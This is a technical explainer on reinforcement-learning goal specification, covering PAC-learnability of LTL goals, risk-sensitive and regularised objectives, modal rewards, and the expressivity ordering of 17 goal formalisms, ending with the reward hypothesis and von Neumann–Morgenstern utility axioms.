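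They also prove a limit on translations that enlarge the environment. Suppose a robot can either stay where it is or jump. Staying is safe at each step with probability 1−δ. Jumping makes the robot safe for good with probability δ and is otherwise fatal. If δ is 0, the robot should stay, because staying is always safe and jumping is always fatal. Raising δ to just 0.001 reverses the right decision, because staying forever is then certain to end badly, while the robot has a one in a thousand chance of surviving a jump.

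Discounted rewards don't have this sensitivity, so a policy that is optimal under slightly wrong probabilities is still close to optimal under the true ones. If each step of the enlarged environment uses at most one step of the original, a small change in the original makes only a small change in the enlarged one. Therefore no such translation from safety goals to discounted reward can be robust, where "robust" means that policies nearly optimal for the reward are also nearly optimal for the goal. Alur and colleagues left open whether allowing unlimited original steps per new step would make a robust translation possible.

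### Can an agent learn an LTL goal?

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can try to learn them. The usual standard for such learning is PAC ("probably approximately correct"). Given an error ε and a failure probability δ, the algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1−δ. The number of samples it needs must be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and must not depend on the transition probabilities. Algorithms that meet this standard exist for discounted rewards.

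Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that its truth can always be determined within some fixed number of steps. "The light is on for the first two steps" is finitary, but "never leave" and "eventually reach the goal" are not. Alur and colleagues independently prove that PAC learning is impossible for safety goals.

In the central example, an agent in a starting state has two buttons. One opens a door to the goal with probability p each time the agent presses it, and the other opens a trapdoor with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The best policy always presses the button that opens the door and reaches the goal with probability 1, but the agent can't tell which button that is until the door or trapdoor opens.

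The probability that nothing opens in N samples is at least (1−p)ᴺ. When that happens, the agent fails at least half the time under one of the two arrangements of the buttons. Its failure probability is therefore at least (1−p)ᴺ/2, and keeping this below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1−p).

No fixed number of samples is enough for every p. With δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 16 samples if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million.

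If a formula isn't finitary, the agent can repeat some pattern forever and get one verdict, although after any number of repetitions a different continuation would reverse that verdict. For "never leave", the pattern is staying in the room. Yang and colleagues build a pair of environments around this pattern to prove that learning the formula is as hard as finding the right button. For finitary formulas, they turn the goal into a reward over a fixed number of steps, which existing PAC algorithms can handle.

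Discounted reward avoids the problem by giving little weight to rewards that arrive late. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99. If p is one in a million, even the right button has a value of only about 0.0001, because the door will probably take too long to open. The agent can choose the wrong button and still be within any reasonable ε of the best policy. PAC guarantees for discounted reward therefore don't help someone who wants the agent to reach the goal eventually.

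Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms for LTL goals. In the two-button example, they varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and used between 10 and 100,000 samples. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. They list several ways to weaken the requirement. A designer can use only finitary goals, or accept an algorithm that reports how good its policy is, even if it sometimes reports only that the policy may be as bad as possible. Guarantees are also possible if the designer knows more about the environment, such as its smallest non-zero transition probability or how long it takes to settle into a steady state.

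Learning in the limit, a weaker standard, requires no such knowledge. Le and colleagues turn the LTL goal into an average-reward problem and then solve a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the permitted error is 1/k and the permitted failure probability is 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. The discount factor eventually passes the Blackwell threshold and the permitted error becomes too small to allow a suboptimal policy, so every policy learned after some round is optimal.

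*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) gives a similar guarantee without discounting. It focuses on reachability because LTL problems reduce to it. Once the environment is paired with an automaton, an algorithm that knows only which transitions are possible can find the states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. The problem is then to maximise the probability of reaching those states.

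At stage k, the algorithm uses 1/2ᵏ as a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition, and sets both the permitted error and the failure probability to 1/2ᵏ. Once the lower bound is correct, each stage has a PAC guarantee. Once the permitted error is also smaller than the gap between the best and second-best values of deterministic stationary policies, any such policy within that error of the best value is exactly optimal. If the smallest transition probability is 0.001 and the gap is 0.01, both conditions hold from stage 10, and the chance that any stage from then on fails is at most 1 in 512.

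The theorem of Le and colleagues already guarantees exactly optimal policies from some round on, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe it as showing only that the values converge. The newer work improves on it by making that round depend on two properties of the environment instead of an unknown discount factor. The algorithm has also been run on standard benchmarks, where it quickly found optimal policies. Someone who uses it without knowing those two properties still can't tell whether that round has passed.

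## What if the goal depends on the spread of returns or on the policy itself?

An LTL formula scores each trajectory, and the policy's score is the average of those scores. A designer may also care how widely the results vary, or how likely the agent is to choose each action.

### Before or after averaging

The courier from earlier can choose a round that always pays 5, or one that pays 11 or nothing with equal probability. A utility of the return, E[f(G)], applies a function f to each possible payment and then averages the results. A function of the expected return, f(E[G]), averages the payments first and then applies f. The table uses the square root for f.

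| Score | Sure 5 | 11 or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 5 | 5.5 |
| Average of the square roots | 2.24 | 1.66 |
| Square root of the average | 2.24 | 2.35 |

Taking the square root of each return before averaging makes the sure 5 the better round. Taking it after averaging doesn't change the ranking, because any increasing function keeps an expected return of 5.5 above one of 5. A function that peaks at 5 would rank the sure round first, but it still wouldn't depend on risk. A round that pays 11 with probability 5/11 and otherwise nothing also has an expected return of 5, so every function of the expected return ties it with the sure 5. The average of the square roots is 1.51 for that round and 2.24 for the sure 5.

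### Why a Markov reward can't express most attitudes to risk

For a single round, the designer can build in risk aversion by using the square roots of 5, 11 and 0 as the rewards. This stops working once rewards add up over time.

Suppose a machine has one state and two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 0, and γ is 0.9. The designer wants a new reward under which every trajectory's return is the square root of its old return. Always choosing the second action has an old return of 0, so that action's new reward must be 0. Always choosing the first has an old return of 10, whose square root is 3.16, so that action's new reward must be 0.316. But a trajectory that receives 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards has an old return of 1, so its new return should be 1, but these rewards make it 0.316. The square root gives the first unit of reward more value than later ones, whereas a Markov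 reward gives it the same value whatever else the agent receives.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version. If two reward functions share a discount factor γ of at least 0.5 and their returns rank all infinite sequences of state-action pairs in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A strictly increasing utility preserves the order of the returns, so a Markov reward can reproduce it only if the utility's graph is a straight line. This rules out the standard risk-averse utilities (exponential, logarithmic, power and quadratic).

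The proof represents each sequence by the discounted number of times it uses each state-action pair. These vectors lie in a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, and each corner is a sequence that repeats one pair forever. Sequences that use only two pairs lie on the edge between two corners. When γ is at least 0.5, they fill the whole edge, because every total from 0 to 1/(1−γ) is the sum of some selection of the numbers 1, γ, γ², …. (At γ = 0.4 there are gaps. For example, no selection adds up to 0.8, because the numbers after 1 add up to only 0.67.) The first return is constant on a flat slice through the centre of the simplex. This slice meets the edges at enough points to determine it, and the second return must be constant at those points too. The slices where each return is constant are therefore parallel, so the two returns differ only by a scale factor and an added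 constant.

The theorem covers every conceivable sequence, including those impossible in a given environment. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state and rewards stop at the ends of the branches. The state then determines how much reward the agent has accumulated, so the designer can express any utility by making each step's reward the increase in f. The courier's single round is a small tree. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the same reward would produce different behaviour in other environments.

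The theorem also concerns returns, not policy orderings. In the machine with two actions, the old reward and its square root both rank stationary policies by how often they choose the rewarded action. So a Markov reward can rank policies correctly in a particular environment without reproducing the utility.

### A separate return for every trajectory

Subramani and colleagues prove that if f can be any function, a utility of the return can express every goal defined by assigning a number to each trajectory and averaging those numbers, which covers far more than attitudes to risk.

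Take the bottling machine with one state and three speeds. Let slow, medium and fast earn 0, 1 and 2, and let γ be 0.25. A trajectory that begins fast, slow, medium, fast has the return

G = 2 + 0/4 + 1/16 + 2/64 + …

Written in base 4, this number begins 2.012, so its digits list the speeds in order. Two different base-4 expansions can equal the same number only if one of them ends in an endless run of 3s, just as 0.999… equals 1 in decimal. The digit 3 never occurs here, so no two trajectories have the same return.

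The proof can also do without digits. Suppose two trajectories first differ at step t. That step separates their returns by at least γᵗ. The rewards at later steps differ by at most 2 each, so together they can make up at most

2(γᵗ⁺¹ + γᵗ⁺² + …) = 2γᵗ⁺¹/(1−γ) = (2/3)γᵗ,

which is too little to close the gap. With n transitions, rewards of 0, 1, …, n−1 work in the same way for any positive γ below 1/n.

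Let F be any function from trajectories to numbers, and let f(G) be the value of F for the one trajectory whose return is G. Then f(G) = F(trajectory) on every run, so the expected values are equal too. For the goal "run at every speed at least once", f is 1 if the digits 0, 1 and 2 all occur in the return, and 0 otherwise. An unrestricted utility of the return can therefore express any reward machine or LTL formula. It can also express limit-average reward, because for stationary policies the average of a trajectory's rewards converges with probability 1.

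Skalse and Abate left open whether their condition on γ could be dropped, and the same example shows that it can't simply be dropped. At γ = 0.25, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 rank trajectories by the first speed, break ties by the second, and so on. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2.5 produce the same ranking, but neither return is a straight-line function of the other.

The construction depends on unlimited precision. Each step of the bottling machine takes up two binary digits, and a standard floating-point number has 53, so it can record about 26 steps. A grid of 11 squares with four moves has 484 conceivable transitions, so each step takes almost nine binary digits and the same number has room for only five steps. Subramani and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with limited precision. The function f may also have to jump between returns that are almost equal, since two trajectories can agree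 for a million steps before one breaks a rule. If f had to be continuous, the expected utility would be continuous in the policy, by the argument used for reward machines, so it could not express "never leave the room".

### Keeping track of past reward

Maximizing a utility of the return usually requires memory, because the best choice depends on what the agent has already earned. Suppose the courier needs more than 10 by the end of the day. The first job pays 10 or nothing with equal chances, and then the courier chooses between the two rounds. If the first job paid 10, the sure 5 always succeeds; if it paid nothing, only the gamble can succeed, with probability 0.5. A courier who chooses this way succeeds with probability 0.75, while one who ignores the first payment succeeds with probability 0.5, whatever the mixture of the two rounds.

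Adding the running total to the state turns this into an ordinary MDP with a reward of 1 at the end if the total is above 10. For another utility function f, the reward at the end is f applied to the total. If rewards are discounted, the state must also record the current discount weight γᵗ.

Exponential utility is easier to handle. If the agent has earned x so far and will earn y, then e^(−α(x+y)) = e^(−αx) e^(−αy). The factor e^(−αx) is the same for every option, so past rewards don't affect the choice. With discounting, the agent only needs to know the time step besides the current state.

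Dynamic programming works backwards from the end to find the best choice at each step. It normally tracks expected returns, while distributional methods track the whole distribution of returns. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) identifies exactly which statistics of the return dynamic programming can evaluate and optimise. The paper finds that distributional methods can optimise only what ordinary dynamic programming already can, and attributes their benefit to more stable learning. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that a distributional method can optimise any expected utility when runs have a fixed length and no discounting. The results are compatible because the second method also puts past reward in the state. If the goal is to exceed a threshold, the running total starts at minus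 the threshold, here −10, and the agent succeeds if the total ends above zero. For infinite discounted runs, it is an open question whether the method can optimise any goal that is not an expected utility.

Another common risk measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share α of outcomes. For α = 0.5 it is 5 for the sure round and 0 for the gamble. It equals the largest value, over all numbers c, of

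c − E[max(c − G, 0)]/α.

For a fixed c, this is an expected utility, so a program can add the running total to the state, solve that problem, and then search for the best c.

### "At least half the time"

Suppose each of a robot's runs consists of one choice between routes A and B. A laboratory wants the robot to take route A on at least half of its runs, to collect enough data, and doesn't care whether it takes route A more often than that.

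Any goal that averages a score over trajectories gives a policy the value pF(A) + (1−p)F(B), where p is the probability of route A. Always taking A must beat never taking it, so F(A) must be higher than F(B). But always taking A must tie with taking it half the time, which requires

F(A) = ½F(A) + ½F(B),

and therefore F(A) = F(B). This contradiction, from Subramani and colleagues, rules out every utility of the return, reward machine, LTL formula and limit-average reward. A function of the expected return can express the goal easily. Pay 1 for route A and 0 for route B, and let f be 1 when the expected return is at least ½ and 0 when it is lower.

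A function of one expected return can also express "exclusive or". Suppose the robot with two shelves gets a reward of −1 for putting red on the left or blue on the right, and 1 for putting blue on the left or red on the right. At γ = 0.9, the expected return is −10 for ab, 10 for ba, and 0 for aa, bb and the robot that tosses a coin for every box. The absolute value of the expected return therefore ranks ab and ba first.

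However, very different policies can have the same expected return. For the earlier goal "run at every speed at least once", a policy that chooses each speed with a fixed probability succeeds with probability 1 if all three probabilities are positive, and with probability 0 otherwise. If slow, medium and fast earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2, then always running at medium speed has the same expected return as choosing each speed with probability 1/3. Every function f must therefore give these two policies the same score, although only the second meets the goal.

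Other rewards don't help. If the three rewards are all different, the middle one is a weighted average of the other two, so some mixture of all three speeds ties with always using the middle one. If two speeds have equal rewards, a policy can replace part of its use of one with the other, and its expected return stays the same. A utility of the return can express this goal, so the two formalisms are incomparable. (A function of several expected returns could express it too, since separate rewards can count each speed.)

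### Rewards for being unpredictable

When the extra term in a regularised objective is entropy, the agent maximises

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + wH(π(sₜ)))],

where H = −Σ p log p, added up over the available actions, and w sets the weight of the term. Subramani and colleagues allow any function of the action probabilities in place of H. Penalties for departing from a reference model in language-model training are of this type.

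Suppose an agent plays a single game of rock, paper, scissors, all rewards are 0 and the entropy weight w is 1. Always playing rock scores 0, dividing evenly between rock and paper scores 0.69, and playing all three equally scores 1.10. The last policy is the only optimal one. No Markov reward, or any other score averaged over trajectories, can make it the only optimal policy in a single game, because a mixed policy's score would be an average of the scores for rock, paper and scissors, which can't be higher than all three. Entropy can because it depends on how likely the player was to make each throw, and a throw of rock looks the same whether it was certain or one of three possibilities.

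A function of one expected return can't reproduce the entropy ranking, for the same reason it failed with the three speeds. The action with the middle reward has the same expected return as some mixture of the other two, so the function must rank them equally, but the mixture has higher entropy.

Regularised objectives still can't express "exclusive or". Under the four deterministic policies, the robot is certain to choose either red or blue, and the extra term has a fixed value for each (zero for both, if the term is entropy). Adding these values has the same effect as changing the rewards for red and blue, so the scores of ab and ba still add up to the same total as those of aa and bb.

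### Goals about where the agent spends its time

Entropy can also measure how evenly an agent spreads its time over the states, which is what the agent tries to maximise in pure exploration. In imitation learning, the agent tries to match an expert's visits. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) treats both goals as minimising a convex function of the occupancy measure. A function is convex if its value halfway between any two points is at most the average of its values at those points. Ordinary rewards and constrained MDPs are special cases of this problem.

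They show that for some convex goals, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. For example, exploration may require a random policy, but every reward has a deterministic optimal policy. Convexity also limits what such goals can express. The robot that tosses a coin for every box has an occupancy measure halfway between those of ab and ba, so a convex goal can't rank it below both, although an unrestricted function of the occupancy measure can.

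Zahavy and colleagues solve the problem with rewards that change during training. In each round, one algorithm sets a reward based on the agent's average behaviour so far, and a standard learning algorithm maximises it. For exploration, the reward for a state and action is −log d − 1, where d is the average share of time the agent has spent on that pair, so rarely visited pairs earn higher rewards. The average of the occupancy measures across rounds converges to an optimal one, and with suitable algorithms the error after K rounds is at most on the order of 1/√K. The last policy alone may be far from optimal, as with the changing penalties for constrained MDPs.

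### One run or many

The occupancy measure is an average over infinitely many runs, but an agent may have only one run. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of a trading strategy that an investor can use only once and a robot that trains in simulation and then has a single attempt in the real world.

Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and should divide its time evenly between them. The "stayer" policy never leaves the starting room, and the "switcher" policy changes rooms at every step. Averaged over infinitely many runs, the robot spends half its time in each room under either policy. The table gives the expected entropy of the split of time between the rooms, pooled over a limited number of runs, each with an even number of steps.

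| Runs pooled | Stayer | Switcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Infinitely many | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The usual objective ranks the two equally, although the stayer explores only one room in each run. For a linear objective, the number of runs makes no difference, because the average of R · d is R times the average of d. Mutti and colleagues find that the two versions also agree for rewards with linear constraints, but differ for imitation, exploration, risk-averse goals and learning diverse skills.

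If small changes in the visits cause only proportionally small changes in the objective, the loss from choosing a policy as if there were infinitely many runs has an upper bound proportional to 1/√n for n runs. Four times as many runs therefore halve the bound. The bound grows with the length of a run and the number of states, but the actual loss on a particular problem may be much smaller.

For a single run of limited length, the problem can be translated into an ordinary MDP whose states are histories. The agent can then act on where it has already been, for example by visiting a room it has neglected. A stationary policy in the original environment may not be enough for a single run, although it always is for infinitely many runs. The translation makes the problem an ordinary MDP, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

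### What the agent could have done

An agent can satisfy the goal "You should always be able to return to the start" without ever going back. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal, because they depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. LTL can't express them in general, because its formulas describe only what happens. Computation tree logic can express many of them, because it can describe the different ways events could continue from a state.

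Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as a function of the state, the action and the whole transition function. For example, the reward could be 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which the agent can't get back to the start.

For one known transition function, the designer can work out which states have a way back and write an ordinary reward. Markov rewards can therefore express modal goals, in the sense of "express" used for the other formalisms. But no single Markov reward works for all transition functions unless the modal reward doesn't depend on the transition function.

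For example, suppose a storeroom's door opens from both sides in one building but locks behind the robot in another. A modal reward gives 1 for each step in the storeroom if the robot can get out, −1 if it can't, and 0 in the hall. In the first building, a robot that goes in and stays there does better than one that never leaves the hall. In the second, it does worse. Yet each robot produces the same trajectory in both buildings, so any fixed score for trajectories, whether a reward function, a reward machine or an LTL formula, must rank the two robots the same way in both.

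Skalse and Abate argue that a separate reward for each environment isn't good enough, because reinforcement learning should work in environments the designer doesn't know. They also see a safety benefit in modal goals. A simulation may underestimate how easily a robot slips from a risky state into an unsafe one, so telling the robot to avoid risky states can be more reliable than telling it to avoid unsafe ones.

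They sketch a learning method in which the agent estimates what it could do as well as what it should do. For the instruction about returning, the agent learns a second value function V, with a reward of 1 for entering the start state and a discount factor close to 1. It then multiplies the main task's reward by tanh(V), which is 0 wherever the start is out of reach. To stay out of states that are only a few steps from danger, the agent uses a V that measures access to unsafe states, with a discount factor of 0.7, and subtracts it from its reward. If a run ends when the agent reaches an unsafe state, V is 1 at one step from that state and 0.04 at ten steps.

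Skalse and Abate expect this method to converge in small environments, but they haven't implemented it. The formula for returning can also cause a problem if the main task has negative rewards, because multiplying a reward of −1 by 0 removes the penalty. That would give the agent a reason to go where it can't get back.

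## How are the proofs built, and what does the complete ordering look like?

Subramani and colleagues compare all 17 formalisms with one another, whereas the comparisons so far have covered only a few at a time. There are 272 ordered pairs of different formalisms. The first formalism can express the second in 124 of these pairs and cannot in the other 148. Subramani and colleagues settle all 272 cases with only 33 propositions and theorems, because most of the answers follow from others.

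### How one separation settles 63 pairs

If a laboratory wants a robot to choose route A on at least half of its runs, it can express this goal as a function of one expected return, but not as a "function of trajectories", meaning any rule that gives each trajectory a number and then averages the numbers.

Reward machines can't express every function of one expected return. Functions of trajectories can express every reward machine, but they can't express the laboratory's goal, which is a function of one expected return, so reward machines can't express it either. Reward machines also can't express every function of the occupancy measure, since these include all functions of one expected return.

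If X cannot express Y, then no formalism that X expresses can express Y or anything that expresses Y. The laboratory's goal shows that functions of trajectories cannot express functions of one expected return. Functions of trajectories express six other formalisms, and eight other formalisms express functions of one expected return, so this result settles 7 × 9 = 63 pairs. All 148 negative answers follow in this way from 13 propositions.

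### Proving that one formalism expresses another

The easiest proofs show that one formalism is a special case of the other. A utility f of the return becomes a Markov reward when f(x) = x, and a goal with k rewards becomes a goal with one reward when k = 1.

Other proofs show that a goal's score depends only on information that the richer formalism can use. One example concerns regularised objectives and trajectory lotteries. A policy's trajectory lottery lists, for every k, the probability of each possible sequence of k steps at the start of a run. (Subramani and colleagues use finite sequences because some sets of infinite trajectories have no well-defined probability.) A function of trajectory lotteries can reproduce a regularised objective only if any two policies with the same lottery have the same score. They do, for the following reasons:

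1. The lottery determines the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and the probability that it is in s and takes action a.
2. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability with which the policy chooses a in s. Two stationary policies with the same lottery therefore choose alike in every state they ever reach.
3. At each step, the two policies have the same expected reward and the same expected extra term, so their scores are equal.

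The remaining proofs use an encoding. The bottling machine's return encodes the speeds, in order, as base-4 digits. Another encoding uses one reward function for each transition, so that the vector of expected returns is the occupancy measure.

### Proving that it does not

To prove that X does not express Y, Subramani and colleagues usually find a property that all goals in X share, then find an environment where some goal in Y lacks it. The table gives the main properties. Earlier sections covered all the examples except the last.

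| Formalism | What all its goals have in common | An ordering that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | The score is linear in the occupancy measure | A different colour on each shelf |
| Reward machines | The score is continuous in the policy | Never leave the room |
| LTL | Each trajectory scores 0 or 1 | Fast, then medium, then slow |
| Limit-average reward | The first n steps make no difference | The first door before the second |
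| Functions of trajectories | The score is an average over trajectories | Route A on at least half the runs |
| Functions of one expected return | Policies with equal expected returns tie | Run at every speed at least once |
| Functions of policies | Each policy has a real number as its score | Ward 1 has strict priority over ward 2 |
| Orderings of occupancy measures | Policies with equal occupancy measures tie | Two policies that differ only in a state they never visit |

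For the last row, suppose a guard robot starts in a lobby, where it can stay or move to a corridor. Once in the corridor, it can never leave, and at each step it either rings an alarm or keeps quiet. Two policies, "ringer" and "quiet", both always stay in the lobby, but in the corridor "ringer" would ring the alarm and "quiet" would keep quiet.

Both policies produce the same trajectory, in which the robot stays in the lobby forever. Under any reward function Rᵢ and discount factor γ, both therefore have the expected return

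Jᵢ = Rᵢ(lobby, stay, lobby)/(1−γ).

So the two policies have the same vector of expected returns, however many reward functions the designer uses, and any ordering of those vectors must rank the policies as tied. A function of policies, however, can give the ringer a score of 1 and every other policy a score of 0.

The owner's preference does not affect what happens in this environment, and any chance of reaching the corridor would remove the problem. If the robot slipped into the corridor with probability 0.001 at each step in the lobby, then at γ = 0.9 the ringer's occupancy measure would include about 0.09 steps of ringing, and the quiet policy's would include none.

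Functions of policies have their own limit, as the hospital cart with strict priorities showed, so they are incomparable with orderings of occupancy measures.

Two more separations come from letting the agent in the two-door example go back. From a hall, it goes through door 1 or door 2 into the same room, where it can stay or return to the hall. It earns 1 for using door 1, 2 for each step it stays in the room, and 0 for using door 2 or returning. An agent that stays in the room forever has a limit-average reward of 2 whichever door it used. An agent that always returns averages 0.5 if it uses door 1 and 0 if it uses door 2.

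No regularised objective can reproduce this ordering. The two agents that stay in the room differ only at their first step, so they tie only if the reward plus the extra term is the same for both doors. But then the two agents that keep returning to the hall also tie, which contradicts the ordering.

Functions of one expected return fail here too, although Subramani and colleagues prove this with a more complicated environment. If the doors have equal rewards, the two returning agents tie. If the rewards differ, consider an agent that tosses a coin to choose a door and then stays in the room. Its expected return lies strictly between those of the agents that always use one door and stay. If it instead leaves the room with a tiny probability at each step, its return barely changes and still lies between them. Some agent that chooses between the doors with different probabilities and never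 leaves has the same return, so the function must rank the two equally, even though the agent that sometimes leaves has a limit average below 2.

### The complete ordering

The 17 formalisms fall into 11 classes. Formalisms in the same class can express exactly the same orderings of stationary policies.

| Class | Equivalent formalisms | Classes directly below |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary orderings of policies | | Functions of policies; orderings of occupancy measures |
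| Functions of policies | | Functions of occupancy measures |
| Orderings of occupancy measures | Orderings of trajectory lotteries; orderings of vectors of expected returns | Functions of occupancy measures |
| Functions of occupancy measures | Functions of trajectory lotteries; functions of several expected returns | Functions of trajectories; regularised objectives; functions of one expected return |
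| Functions of trajectories | Utilities of one return; utilities of several returns | Reward machines; LTL; limit-average reward |
| Regularised objectives | | Markov reward |
| Functions of one expected return | | Markov reward |
| Reward machines | | Markov reward |
| LTL | | None |
| Limit-average reward | | None |
| Markov reward | | None |

If you can get from one class to another by going down the table one step at a time, the first can express everything the second can. In 40 of the 55 pairs of classes, one class is more expressive than the other, and the remaining 15 pairs are incomparable. Regularised objectives, functions of one expected return, reward machines, LTL and limit-average reward are all incomparable with one another.

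Constrained goals have no separate row. ConSat scores each policy by a real-valued function of two expected returns, so it falls under functions of occupancy measures, as do the convex goals of Zahavy and colleagues. LexMax, which applies strict priorities, generally requires orderings of occupancy measures.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls reward machines less expressive than LTL, which doesn't contradict the table. The paper compares the event sequences that each formalism can describe, whereas the table compares policy orderings, and a reward machine can rank three speeds in a way that no LTL formula can.

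Some newer formalisms are not among the 17. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* combines a reward machine with a limit average. This combination expresses limit-average reward, since the machine may have a single state. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* allows more general machines, whose transitions may be random, nondeterministic, or taken without a step in the environment. Both papers aim to preserve the best policies, not the full ordering, so their theorems don't show whether these combinations express LTL in the sense used here.

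### What changes when policies have memory?

The ordering applies to stationary policies. If goals must also rank history-dependent policies, all 148 negative answers remain true, but some of the positive ones fail.

Suppose one shelf robot tosses a coin to choose the colour of every box, and another tosses a coin once and uses that colour forever. At every step, each robot is equally likely to put down a red or a blue box, whichever shelf it is at, so their occupancy measures are the same at every discount factor. But under the reward machine that rewards a change of colour, the first robot has an expected return of 4.5 at γ = 0.9 and the second has a return of 0.

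Orderings of occupancy measures, near the top of the table, can therefore no longer express reward machines, which are near the bottom. Orderings of trajectory lotteries still can, because only the first robot ever puts down a red box followed by a blue one. So the two kinds of ordering are no longer equivalent, and the 11 classes become 13.

Subramani and colleagues leave 34 pairs open for history-dependent policies. Each pair concerns what a goal can express if it depends only on occupancy measures or expected returns. The example of the two robots shows that the answer is negative for 20 pairs, including those with LTL, because the formula "always red or always blue" is certain to hold for the second robot and has probability 0 for the first. The answer is positive for six more because the occupancy measure still determines every expected return. The other eight involve regularised objectives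 and limit-average reward, which must first be redefined. A regularised objective depends on the policy's action probabilities in each state, but a history-dependent policy can change these between visits, and its limit-average reward may not exist.

Whether functions of trajectories can express limit-average reward depends on how that reward is defined. Subramani and colleagues prove that they can, but assume that the average reward of every trajectory converges. The paper on omega-regular and mean-payoff objectives avoids this assumption by using the lower limit of the expected average, and the result fails under that definition.

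To see why, suppose action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. One plan takes a once, b twice, a four times, b eight times and so on, so its average reward keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. A second plan swaps the two actions. The lower limit of each plan's average is 1/3. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between the plans has an expected average of exactly 1/2 after any number of steps, so it ranks above both. A function of trajectories would have to give the coin toss the average of the two plans' scores, which can't be higher than both.

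### What changes when the formalisms have limits?

Several of the equivalences depend on very generous definitions. Subramani and colleagues doubt that better definitions would solve this, because people can exploit the details of almost any formal definition. They propose repeating the comparison with limits on numerical precision, the number of rewards, and the functions designers may apply to returns.

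Limiting a formalism can only remove orderings that it can express. So if X does not express Y, limiting Y might change that, but limiting X can't. If X does express Y, the reverse is true.

Utilities of the return would lose the most expressive power, because the encoding that makes them equivalent to functions of trajectories needs unlimited precision. Subramani and colleagues suggest that in many practical situations, functions of trajectories are strictly more expressive than utilities of several returns, which are strictly more expressive than utilities of a single return.

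Limiting the number of rewards would have a similar effect on functions of several expected returns. If the limit is one, they become functions of one expected return, which can't express reward machines, LTL or limit-average reward.

Which goals can be expressed also depends on the allowed shapes of the function. If a function of one expected return must be strictly increasing, it ranks policies exactly as the Markov reward inside it does, so the two classes express the same goals. If the function may also be flat in places, it can still express the laboratory's goal, but not the goal of a different colour on each shelf. Such a function can score ab above aa only if ab has the higher expected return, and by the sum identity for the shelves, ab and ba cannot both have higher returns than aa and bb.

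### Expressive power and difficulty

Subramani and colleagues argue that no formalism is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods. They only suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general, and they don't measure how difficulty increases with expressive power. Abel and Ho likewise treat expressive power as only one of the questions to ask about a way of stating goals.

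Even the grid of 11 squares has millions of deterministic policies, so writing down an arbitrary ordering of policies is impractical there. But a formalism lower in the table isn't always easier to use. Reward machines are above Markov reward, yet they reduce to an ordinary MDP with a larger state. No algorithm can give a PAC guarantee for an LTL formula such as "never leave the room", even though LTL has nothing below it in the table.

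## Do rational preferences always reduce to a Markov reward?

In the comparison of the 17 formalisms, any ranking of policies counts as a goal. Someone who thinks Markov rewards are enough can object that many of these rankings are not goals a reasonable person would have. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports on a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas applied the idea to people's moral judgements as well as to machines.

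"Exclusive or" shows that Markov rewards cannot express every ordering, but the hypothesis does not imply that they can. The example refutes the hypothesis only if the shelf owner's wish counts as a goal in Sutton's sense. If a goal is just one deterministic policy, the hypothesis is trivially true, because the copying reward always works. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, choose a definition between these extremes. They treat a goal as a set of preferences about what happens, and ask which conditions those preferences must meet for a reward to represent them.

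### A utility for every trajectory

A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, such as the one that a policy produces in an environment. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proposed four axioms for rational preferences between lotteries. Writing A ≿ B for "A is at least as good as B", and pA + (1−p)C for a lottery that leads to A with probability p and otherwise to C, the axioms are:

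- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- *Independence*: A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when each outcome can be given a number, its utility, such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher average utility. Continuity gives a way to find these numbers. Let the courier's best outcome, a payment of 11, have utility 1 and the worst, no payment, have utility 0. If the courier is indifferent between a sure 5 and a 67 per cent chance of 11 with nothing otherwise, then 5 has utility 0.67. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so the utilities are unique only up to a positive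 scale factor and an added constant.

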